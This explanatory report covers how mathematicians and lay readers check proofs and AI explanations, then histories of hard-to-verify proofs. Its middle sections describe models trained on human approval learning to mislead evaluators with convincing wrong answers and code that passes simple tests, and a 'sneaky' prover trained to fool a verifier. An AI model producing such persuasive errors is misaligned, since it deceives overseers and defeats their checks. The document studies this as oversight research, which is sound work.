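Eye movements give some idea of what the mathematicians did during their two minutes. The eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second and then jump to another. In a demanding task, people mostly look at what they are thinking about.

The students and the mathematicians each spent about six minutes in total on the formulae in the six arguments, but the mathematicians spent roughly two minutes longer on the words between them. Formulae therefore took up 55% of the students' time and 45% of the mathematicians'. A writer uses the words between formulae to state how one line is supposed to follow from another, so this result supports Selden and Selden's suspicion that students check the algebra and pay less attention to the logic.

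The mathematicians also moved between lines more often than the students, about 79 times per argument compared with 53. Nearly all the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason that leads from one line to the next. To test this, they counted how often each person went from a line to the one before and back while reading the argument with the planted error. They compared transitions that need a reason with those that don't, such as a line that only introduces a definition. The mathematicians made 14.9 more of these return movements at transitions that need a reason than at those that don't, and the students made 5.0 more.

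That comparison is weaker than it looks. Six transitions needed a reason and only two did not, so if the figures are raw totals, as the description suggests, a reader who moved back and forth more often at every line would also show a bigger difference. Researchers also can't tell from eye movements whether a reader found the reason they were looking for. The result still agrees with the verdicts, because the planted error is in a line with few formulae and a claim stated in words.

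The recordings also contradict what mathematicians say about their own reading. Several of Weber's participants told him that they first skim a proof to get the overall picture and then go back for the details. Readers who do this should look at the last line early, but the Loughborough mathematicians first looked at it, on average, halfway through their reading time. One of them said afterwards that she normally scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed no initial scan.

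The arguments may have been too short to need skimming, and people may read differently when they want to understand a proof rather than judge it. But the students in Selden and Selden's study were no more reliable in describing how they read. Their accounts sounded thorough and competent. They said they checked every step, and several said they would try an example, though few did. Someone's report that they went through a document step by step is weak evidence of what they tested. A record of what they recomputed or tried to refute would be better evidence.

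### How a mathematician accepts a step

Weber's transcripts come closer to showing what happens at each line. His participants read 225 statements that they could reasonably have judged true or false. They accepted 122 immediately and without comment, rejected 20, and could not decide about 6. They were unsure about the other 77 at first, then satisfied themselves that each one followed.

How they did so is the most surprising part of the study:

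| What satisfied the mathematician | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| A small proof of their own | 15 |
| An informal argument | 33 |
| Examples | 19 |
| Something else | 10 |

One of the harder arguments uses the fact that every positive whole number is an odd number multiplied by a power of 2 (where the power can be 1). A participant tried 1 through 6 and 8, found no exception, and accepted the fact. A later step in the argument is that 3^a + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 if a is even. He tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on.

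Both statements are true. The second follows because 3^a is then a power of 9, and 9 leaves a remainder of 1. But testing a single example is a poor way to find a false statement. Someone who tested the planted error with the number 5 would have missed it, though 9 would have exposed it. The mathematicians were partly checking and partly making well-informed guesses. Weber suggests that they may have seen how to turn their examples into a proof, or may have wanted only a high degree of confidence before reading on. His data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

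Six of the eight participants said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. Four said they would be readier to assume a dubious line was wrong if a student had written it, but would try to work out what a colleague meant. This is a sensible use of limited time, because a colleague's strange line is more likely to have a good reason behind it. It also means that readers try harder to make sense of a trusted author's errors. One participant said he would probably just believe a published proof in an unfamiliar field.

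All eight wanted more from reading a proof than to see whether it was correct, and three said that they often cared more about the ideas than about the validity. So even people who are good at checking leave much of what they read unchecked, because they are reading for another purpose.

### When experts disagree

The 12 Loughborough mathematicians gave 36 verdicts on the three arguments without a clear mistake, and the verdicts split evenly. Five of the mathematicians rejected the proof by cases, which Selden and Selden regard as valid. One of the five complained that the author had most of the ingredients but had put them in the wrong order.

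They split six to six on the calculus argument. It starts from the standard rule that the integral of x^k is x^(k+1)/(k + 1) plus a constant, for any k other than −1. With a suitable constant, this becomes (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1). The next step is to take the limit of this expression as k approaches −1. The limit is ln x, the natural logarithm, which is the correct integral of 1/x. For x = 2, the expression is 0.6956 when k = −0.99 and 0.6934 when k = −0.999, and ln 2 is 0.6931.

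The conclusion is correct, but the argument assumes without justification that the integral of the limit equals the limit of the integrals. The mathematicians also raised other doubts. One could not tell which definitions of the exponential and the logarithm the author was using, or therefore whether the argument was circular, though she expected it to work. Another thought the argument was probably valid but had many hidden assumptions.

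Mathematicians may split like this because some missed a problem that others saw, in which case those who missed it should change their minds when somebody points it out. Or they may all have seen much the same things but applied different standards.

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof from undergraduate calculus was valid. Again, the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to call the argument valid. Those who called it valid were less confident than those who didn't, but they usually kept to their verdict when shown a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. This suggests that the mathematicians had different standards. Some may just have been reluctant to back down,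 although one might expect less confident people to give way more easily.

The Gap produced a similar disagreement. All eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed that a well-known theorem would fill the gap in the argument: if a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. The theorem supplies the property that 3 has and 4 lacks. But the argument doesn't mention it, and they didn't know whether the student's class had proved it yet. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said that it depended on what the student was allowed to assume. Another reasoned that the theorem could not have been available, because it would have made the exercise too trivial to set.

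So the dispute was over what the author could leave out. At Loughborough, 14 of 18 students rejected The Gap, compared with 7 of 12 mathematicians. The difference is too small to mean much, but it may be that some students thought part of the argument was missing when the mathematicians thought it only lacked a reference.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, nevertheless found a strong consensus among mathematicians that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. They asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might see them differently.

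Five of 12 mathematicians rejected the proof by cases even though it also uses standard methods, so the consensus may depend on how well the proof is written and on what the question seems to be asking. A mathematician might answer "Is this a proof?" differently from "Would you give this student full marks?" Auditors should therefore settle beforehand what a claim may assume and how much of the reasoning its author must supply. Otherwise two auditors can notice the same omission in a safety argument and report opposite findings without either making a mistake.

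### The feeling of having understood

The Converse is short and its algebra is simple, so the student who found it the easiest argument to understand was probably right. Her mistake was to treat this as a reason to believe that it proved the theorem. Selden and Selden found that the students generally relied on whether an argument made sense to them. They had spent years reading textbook proofs that they could safely assume were correct, so arguments that made sense to them had rarely turned out to be wrong.

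Psychologists call the mistaken belief that one has understood a text the "illusion of knowing." A related effect, the "illusion of explanatory depth," is people's tendency to think they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. When they are asked to write out a full explanation, they tend to lower their rating of their own understanding, because they come to a part they can't fill in.

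KC reread The Gap several times, then tried to expand it on paper. She could explain how the author got from n² = 3x to n·n = 3x, but not how they got from there to "3 divides n". At first she wondered whether the fault was hers. Writing out the argument had led her to the exact step where it fails, which rereading had not done.

As a remedy, researchers have tested teaching people to self-explain, which means stopping at each line to explain to themselves why it is there and how it connects with what they already know. Inglis and Alcock describe an experiment in which school pupils who explained a biology text to themselves as they read learned significantly more than pupils who read it twice. In another study, short training materials raised scores on a comprehension test by 30%. The comparison with reading twice is useful for anyone who plans to make a report safer by having people reread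 it.

But those experiments measured how well people understood correct texts. Finding errors is a different task, and self-explanation could even interfere with it. A person who is good at supplying reasons may supply one that the author never had, as mathematicians did for The Gap. Inglis and Alcock therefore suggest more specific training, in which people decide whether a step needs a reason, work out what the reason would be, and then judge whether it is true. That final judgment would catch the planted error, because its missing reason is easy to imagine but false.

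### From one page to a hundred

The mathematicians' perfect record on the clearly flawed arguments is weak evidence of how well they would check long, specialist work. All twenty who read the planted error rejected it. Even if they had been drawn at random from the profession, the result would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a miss rate of up to about one in seven for that one error. A referee or auditor may have to check hundreds of steps, many of them harder to judge than this one.

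One of Weber's harder arguments was a valid proof, about twenty lines long, concerning numbers that equal the sum of their smaller divisors. Four of the eight mathematicians accepted it, three couldn't decide, and one said it was probably valid but that he would need more time. None of them worked in number theory, and none spent more than 20 minutes on any one proof. Weber points out that checking a proof thoroughly may take weeks, and that mathematicians with that much time might reason differently. They could also ask the author, look up a reference or consult a colleague, which these experiments didn't allow.

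The participants had also been told to look for errors, and had to judge whether each argument was valid. Someone who opens a published paper or a company's report usually assumes it is correct and reads to find out what it says. A study of people who are looking for errors probably overestimates how many such a reader would notice.

Published mathematics contains errors that everyone missed at first. Greiffenhagen, writing about how mathematicians check one another's work, cites a 1935 catalogue of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. He also quotes an editor's half-joking estimate that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Neither figure gives an error rate, because the catalogue does not count correct papers and the estimate combines misprints with mistakes that invalidate a proof. Measuring how well readers check long work would require knowing where all the errors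 are, and for a long specialist proof nobody knows that until the checking is finished.

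## Experiments on people who read explanations written by AI

A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as well as a right one, so researchers can show people an explanation for the wrong answer and see whether they notice the error.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 American adults answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's answer was wrong half the time, which the participants didn't know. Some of its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation written by ChatGPT, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got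 right, which meant that few participants could rely on what they already knew.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Kim and colleagues don't report this apparent small gain in telling right answers from wrong ones as statistically significant. They conclude that explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but participants still did little better than chance, partly because the questions were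 chosen to mislead them.

The ranking also depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone, because doubting right answers would lower their scores more than accepting wrong ones. Someone who agreed with everything would score 90%, so a high score is poor evidence that people are checking. How they respond to wrong answers is more informative.

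Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the web, but when Theta gave sources, the links were real and relevant, and participants could have used them to check its answer in a minute or two. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. On questions where Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants got only 37.0% right when they opened a link, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. Those who opened links may already have been more careful people. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They checked sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the main experiment, possibly because they were being watched.

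Participants could have caught some wrong answers without consulting a source, because three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share just under half. Participants still agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. This suggests that the contradictions helped, although three questions are too few to rule out some other difference between the two sets of questions.

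### Confidence without discrimination

The participants also rated how well Theta justified its answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. When it gave an explanation without sources, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51. Much like the student who found The Converse the easiest proof to understand, the readers could not tell from their impression of quality whether an answer was right. Explanations still made them more confident, even when Theta was wrong.

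Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this effect more directly. Their participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which is the probability it assigns internally to its answer and which users don't normally see. They used two measures:

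- *Calibration error.* Group the estimates into ranges, find the gap in each range between the average estimate and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of estimates. Suppose someone gives 90% to 30 answers, of which 18 are right, and 50% to 10 answers, of which 5 are right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0, so the error is 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225. Zero is ideal.
- *Discrimination.* Pick one right and one wrong answer at random. Discrimination (AUC) is the probability that the right one got the higher estimate. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

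A person can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. If a model is right 55% of the time and someone rates every answer as 55% likely to be right, their calibration error is zero, but their ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Each cell below gives calibration error, then discrimination.

| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.141 / 0.781 |
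| Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.165 / 0.593 |
| Readers of explanations worded to match the model's confidence | 0.150 / 0.694 | 0.225 / 0.652 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

The models had useful information about which of their answers were doubtful, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of it. With GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, most of the readers' calibration error came from overconfidence.

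Longer explanations made this worse. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write long explanations, short ones and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's long versions had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Readers were more confident the longer the text was, but no better at telling right from wrong. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. (Both figures are low partly because the researchers had varied the expressed certainty without regard to how confident the model was.)

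To test the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed these data, keeping only the cases where the two happened to match. The last row of the table shows the result. It is inflated because they used the same data to choose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". But for GPT-3.5, the average discrimination across all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.649, compared with 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

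Saying "I am not sure" can therefore help a reader even though it gives them nothing to check. The reasons given for the uncertainty may be worthless. For example, GPT-3.5 had to explain why it was unsure that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. It wrote that they might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could rarely have checked the model's answers. Most lacked the expertise for the multiple-choice questions, which went up to professional level, and those given short-answer questions were told not to look anything up. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording of the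 explanations to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates of whether its answers were right, but did not improve their own answers.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Before chatbots were common, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran experiments on three datasets with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. They only made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

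Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best human-AI team. In that case, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their score. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, an explanation could help even if nobody reads it, as long as its presence makes people trust the AI more. Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by studying people who were about as good at the task as the AI. These participants were capable of judging the AI's advice, but might have had to redo the task to judge it.

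Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations did reduce over-reliance, meaning agreement with an AI when it is wrong. In five studies with 731 participants, people had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. The researchers argue that people weigh up whether engaging with an explanation is worth the effort, so over-reliance isn't simply a fixed flaw in human thinking. Participants could in principle check any answer by solving the maze, and a good explanation gave them a quicker way to check.

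*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer, which fits both results. An account of the AI's reasoning may be interesting, and even accurate, without letting the reader do this.

Suppose an AI that is wrong one time in five tells you that a maze leads to exit B. You earn $1 for a right answer and value your time at 10 cents a minute. Solving the maze yourself takes four minutes, and you always get it right. If the AI draws its path, you can trace it in half a minute to see whether it crosses a wall.

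| What you do | Average earnings, less the cost of your time |
|---|---|
| Accept the answer unchecked | $0.80 |
| Solve the maze yourself | $1.00 − $0.40 = $0.60 |
| Trace the path, and solve the maze only if the path fails | $1.00 − $0.05 − (0.2 × $0.40) = $0.87 |

With the path, checking is the best choice. Suppose the AI instead explains that it chose B because the passages on that side look more open. You can read this in a few seconds, but you would have to solve the maze to test it, so accepting the answer is the better choice. The explanation may make you more comfortable accepting it, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. If the reward rises to $3, solving the maze yourself earns $2.60 and accepting the answer earns $2.40, so solving it is worthwhile even without a path. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that payment matters.

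The same calculation suggests that people will check less as AI systems improve. With $1 at stake, tracing the path stops being worthwhile once the AI is wrong less than about one time in twelve. It is still worthwhile for an auditor when a missed error does far more harm, but only if someone has arranged for the auditor to lose something too when that happens.

Even a path drawn to B shows only that B is an exit, not that it is the nearest one. Fok and Weld think that for most tasks, no method of explanation makes an answer easy to verify, so better explanations can help only to a limited extent.

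People don't always check an explanation, even when checking is easy. Participants usually accepted Theta's self-contradictory answers, though anyone could have caught the contradictions by comparing statements within a single paragraph. Explanations still seem to be useful only if they are easy to verify.

### Training on approval

The models in these experiments had no chance to learn what their readers would miss, but ordinary training can give models that chance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. If the raters approve of convincing mistakes, the training rewards the model for making them.

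Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained one version on ratings of such arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote programs. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people rely on a few simple tests.

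People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both times.

| Task and training signal | Time limit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
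| Programs, two simplest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models had improved. After the models were trained on ratings of arguments, the evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The evaluators did not have time to check the passages properly. A passage had about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. The evaluators used their full three minutes and had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find in the text. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

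Ten minutes was enough time for some real checking of the programs. The evaluators, all students with Python experience, could run the code on their own test cases. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. The trained model's code was harder to read, so they relied more on tests, and the code was good at passing the kind of tests they wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to find.

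The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, since Wen and colleagues chose a reward that imitates a lazy checker. The result for general preferences is harder to dismiss, because developers commonly train on preference data. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were under time pressure, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems or to patient experts. Wen and colleagues also showed that reinforcement learning itself wasn't the cause, because when they rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

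Training on approval also reduced self-contradiction, one of the signs that had helped Kim and colleagues' participants. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself, sometimes arguing for A at the start and B at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. A spot check would have found fewer contradictions, even though the answers were no better.

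### Training for checkability

Developers can also reward a model for explanations that a weaker checker can judge correctly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school arithmetic problems with known answers. By "legible" they mean that a solution is clear and easy to check. Their method borrows from interactive proofs, but both the prover and the verifier are language models:

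1. Take a large model as the prover and a much smaller one as the verifier. In one of the main runs the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size. Give them separate sets of problems to train on.
2. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. Train the prover in two roles, assigned at random. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role it earns one for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
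4. Stop when the sneaky solutions score as well as the helpful ones. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material, restart both models from their original state, and repeat.

Unlike the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the verifier learned from the mistakes that fooled it. Over the rounds, the prover needed more and more training to fool it, and the flaws became subtler. One sneaky solution failed on statement fidelity because it used an equation that didn't match the words of the problem.

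Kirchner and colleagues then gave human checkers 45 seconds per solution. That was long enough to check a few clear lines of arithmetic, and the checkers could reliably tell right from wrong in the original model's solutions, but not in those of a model trained only to get the right answer. That model began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI, checkers with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

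With the prover-verifier game, the checkers became faster and more accurate on the helpful solutions from round to round. By the end, they did as well as they had with the original model's solutions. The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

People also became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions over the rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as possibly flawed. The procedure therefore produces, as a by-product, a model that is good at deceiving people. That model may be useful for training critics, but its output should not be mistaken for the helpful prover's.

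The method needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it on only one, fairly easy collection. It also seems to need a verifier of the right size. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than the one in the main run, while using one as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow. When they instead rewarded the prover only for the verifier's approval, whether or not the answer was correct, people's accuracy showed no significant change between rounds in another possibly flawed pilot.

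The legibility tax may be avoidable. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it. A follow-up paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separates the two jobs. One model trains only to solve problems, and a second, the "translator", learns to rewrite the first model's finished solutions so that a weaker system can check them. A person who checks the translation learns whether the solution is correct, which is enough if they only need the answer, but they don't learn how the first model found it.

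## Proofs that took longer to check than to write

The human checkers in the prover-verifier experiments had 45 seconds for each solution. Some mathematical proofs have taken others longer to check than they took to write, and the best-known cases are well documented.

### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border match. (Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point don't count as neighbours.) The English barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. His plan was this:

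1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible.
2. Find a country with at most five neighbours. Every map has one.
3. Shrink that country to a point. The new map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it.
4. Put the country back. If its neighbours use all four colours, rearrange the colours until one is free.

The last step is trivial if the country has at most three neighbours. Suppose it has four, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. We find all the countries that can be reached from the red neighbour through red and blue countries. If the blue neighbour isn't among them, we swap red and blue in all of them, which turns the red neighbour blue and frees red. If the blue neighbour is among them, a path of red and blue countries separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. We can then swap green and yellow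 in all the countries reachable from the green neighbour through green and yellow countries, which frees green because the yellow neighbour doesn't change.

When a country had five neighbours, Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem sometimes needed two colour swaps. Each swap is harmless alone, but the first can create a path between countries that makes the second fail. The proof had stood for 11 years when Percy Heawood published a map in 1890 on which the two swaps together give neighbouring countries the same colour. The error was easy to miss because the theorem is true and each swap looks correct when a reader checks it separately.

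In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that follows the plan of Kempe's failed proof but replaces the troublesome country with a long list of larger arrangements of countries. They had to show that every map in question contains an arrangement from the list, and they used a computer to show that none of the arrangements can occur in a smallest counterexample.

Granville (2023) says in *Accepted proofs* that the list had 1,478 arrangements, and he describes a 487-step procedure that was difficult to verify. He has heard that readers found quite a few mistakes. Each was fairly easy to repair, but there were so many that few people in the field trusted the details. In 1996 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a new version of the proof with 633 arrangements and 32 steps. Granville thinks strong mathematicians in the area could satisfy themselves within a day or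 two that the steps cover every case. Georges Gonthier finished formalizing this version in the proof assistant Coq in 2005.

Mathematicians therefore trust the theorem largely because people wrote a proof that was easier to check, and less because anyone succeeded in checking the 1976 proof.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. The balls in such a pile fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof similar to the four-colour proof. Any counterexample would contain a ball with an unusually crowded neighbourhood, which the proof represents as a network of points and lines. One program lists all the networks that could arise, and others show that no real arrangement of balls fits any of them.

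Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that a panel of twelve referees worked for years until they were exhausted and quit. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias wrote that the referees had checked many specific assertions and found them "essentially correct in every case". They were strongly convinced of the approach but could not certify the whole proof. The proof did not appear in full until 2006, nearly eight years after submission.

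The referees had, in effect, made a large spot check, which is a weak test of an argument that one false step can ruin. The proof did contain an error. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that it was in the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the text. The error was later corrected, and the conjecture still held.

Frustrated by the delay, Hales announced in January 2003 that he would formalize the proof. The project, called Flyspeck, finished in 2014. Groups centred on Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi wrote about half a million lines of code, which Hales estimates took 20 work years. The original proof had taken Hales four and a half years of full effort, with Ferguson's help for most of that time, or perhaps eight work years in total. On this rough estimate, the formal check took more than twice as much labour as the proof.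 The comparison is a little unfair, because the team also wrote libraries of basic geometry and a largely new proof.

A computer can now repeat the check without all that labour:

| Part of the proof | Proof assistant | Time to run |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical text | HOL Light | About 5 hours |
| Calculations that rule out each network | HOL Light | Less than a day |
| Complete list of the networks | Isabelle | Less than a day |
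| About a thousand inequalities | HOL Light | About 5,000 processor hours |

Three groups, including an anonymous referee, have run all the parts. One member of the team also exported the main part to a different proof assistant, which accepted it.

As Hales made the text precise enough for a computer, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide up the space around the balls, and Hales rebuilt the argument on it. He writes that until shortly before the end, improving the mathematics always advanced the project more than formalizing what he had. The team corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. But because they didn't formalize the 1998 proof itself, they can't say how reliable it was, and they decline to claim that it or its computer code is free of errors.

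Part of the check still depends on a person. The list of networks comes from Isabelle, while the rest of the proof is in HOL Light. Someone translated the statement about the list by hand, and the translation is an unproved assumption in HOL Light. Hales calls this the weakest link in the project. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) named a complete proof in a single assistant as the ultimate aim, and Hales's retrospective describes this as still in progress. Hales also had difficulty with an old program for generating networks, which he had written without planning to verify it. He had to prove correct a HOL Light translation of an Isabelle translation of a translation of the Java program, which he describes as very unpleasant.

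### Sixty-eight pages by Perelman

Much of the difficulty in checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture came from the volume of computation, while Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was hard to check because it was so short.

In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether a finite three-dimensional space with no edge must be a three-dimensional sphere, apart from stretching and bending, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Richard Hamilton proposed answering this by letting the space's shape even out over time, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. The process can develop singularities, places where the space pinches off, and Grigori Perelman showed how to control them and cut them out. He posted three preprints, of 39, 22 and 7 pages, between November 2002 and July 2003, and never submitted them to a journal.

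Three pairs of mathematicians wrote out the details of Perelman's proof. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu's 2006 account is 328 journal pages long, John Morgan and Gang Tian's 2007 book is more than 500 pages, and the 2008 published version of Bruce Kleiner and John Lott's notes is 269 pages. These lengths include background that Perelman assumed his readers knew. The scope also differs, because Perelman aimed to prove a more general theorem in his first two preprints. Kleiner and Lott found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in the preprints, but concluded that Perelman's own methods could fix them all.

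Unlike the Kepler referees, who left little for others to build on, these authors produced texts that anyone with the background can study. The texts also helped people working with proof assistants. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) presents a Lean proof that follows Morgan and Tian's book. Another team, which includes the mathematician Bennett Chow, announced an independent formalization. These formalizations came 24 years after Perelman's first preprint.

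### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

Experts could fill Perelman's gaps because he used a language they already knew. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University invented a new one.

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor for which a + b = c. R is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, and it is usually larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so R is 210. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so R is only 30. The conjecture is that such exceptions are rare, in the sense that for any exponent greater than 1, c exceeds R raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

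Mochizuki announced a proof in 2012, in four preprints that Granville puts at about 500 pages. It rests on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. Mochizuki turned down requests to explain it in more standard terms because he thought he had defined everything clearly and experts had a responsibility to study the work from first principles. Most of them would have had to interrupt their own research for a long time to do that. Vesselin Dimitrov derived a consequence of the original claim and found counterexamples to that consequence. Mochizuki then weakened the claim just enough to avoid them, and some people wondered whether more counterexamples would follow.

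Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix translated as much of Mochizuki's theory as they could into familiar language. They got stuck at Corollary 3.12, and in 2018 they went to Kyoto to discuss it with him. He told them they had oversimplified the theory. They were not persuaded, and wrote in their report that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

In April 2020 Kyoto University announced that *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* would publish Mochizuki's proof. Mochizuki is the journal's editor-in-chief, but its editors said he had recused himself, according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020). Despite that title, the papers did not come out until 2021. *Latest on abc*, a blog post from the day of the announcement, called it unheard of for a major journal to publish a proof of an important result while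 experts publicly maintained that it was flawed. Scholze said his judgement had not changed. The German magazine Spektrum reports in *Eine neue Geometrie* that much of the field still considers the conjecture open and the theory faulty.

In both the Kepler case and this one, outsiders could learn little from publication about whether the proof was correct. The Kepler referees believed the proof but couldn't certify it, and Mochizuki's journal accepted a proof that the best-known independent checkers had rejected.

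Both sides of the abc dispute could in principle accept a formalization as a way to settle it. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) describes a plan by researchers from Japan, the Netherlands and Canada to formalize the field that IUT grew out of and then verify IUT itself. Mochizuki's *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), an April progress report, presents "skeletal" Lean code for the step that leads to Corollary 3.12. The project's own work was still incomplete in July. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) describes a meeting the project held that month on its current evaluation, the remaining issues and the relationship to Scholze and Stix's report.

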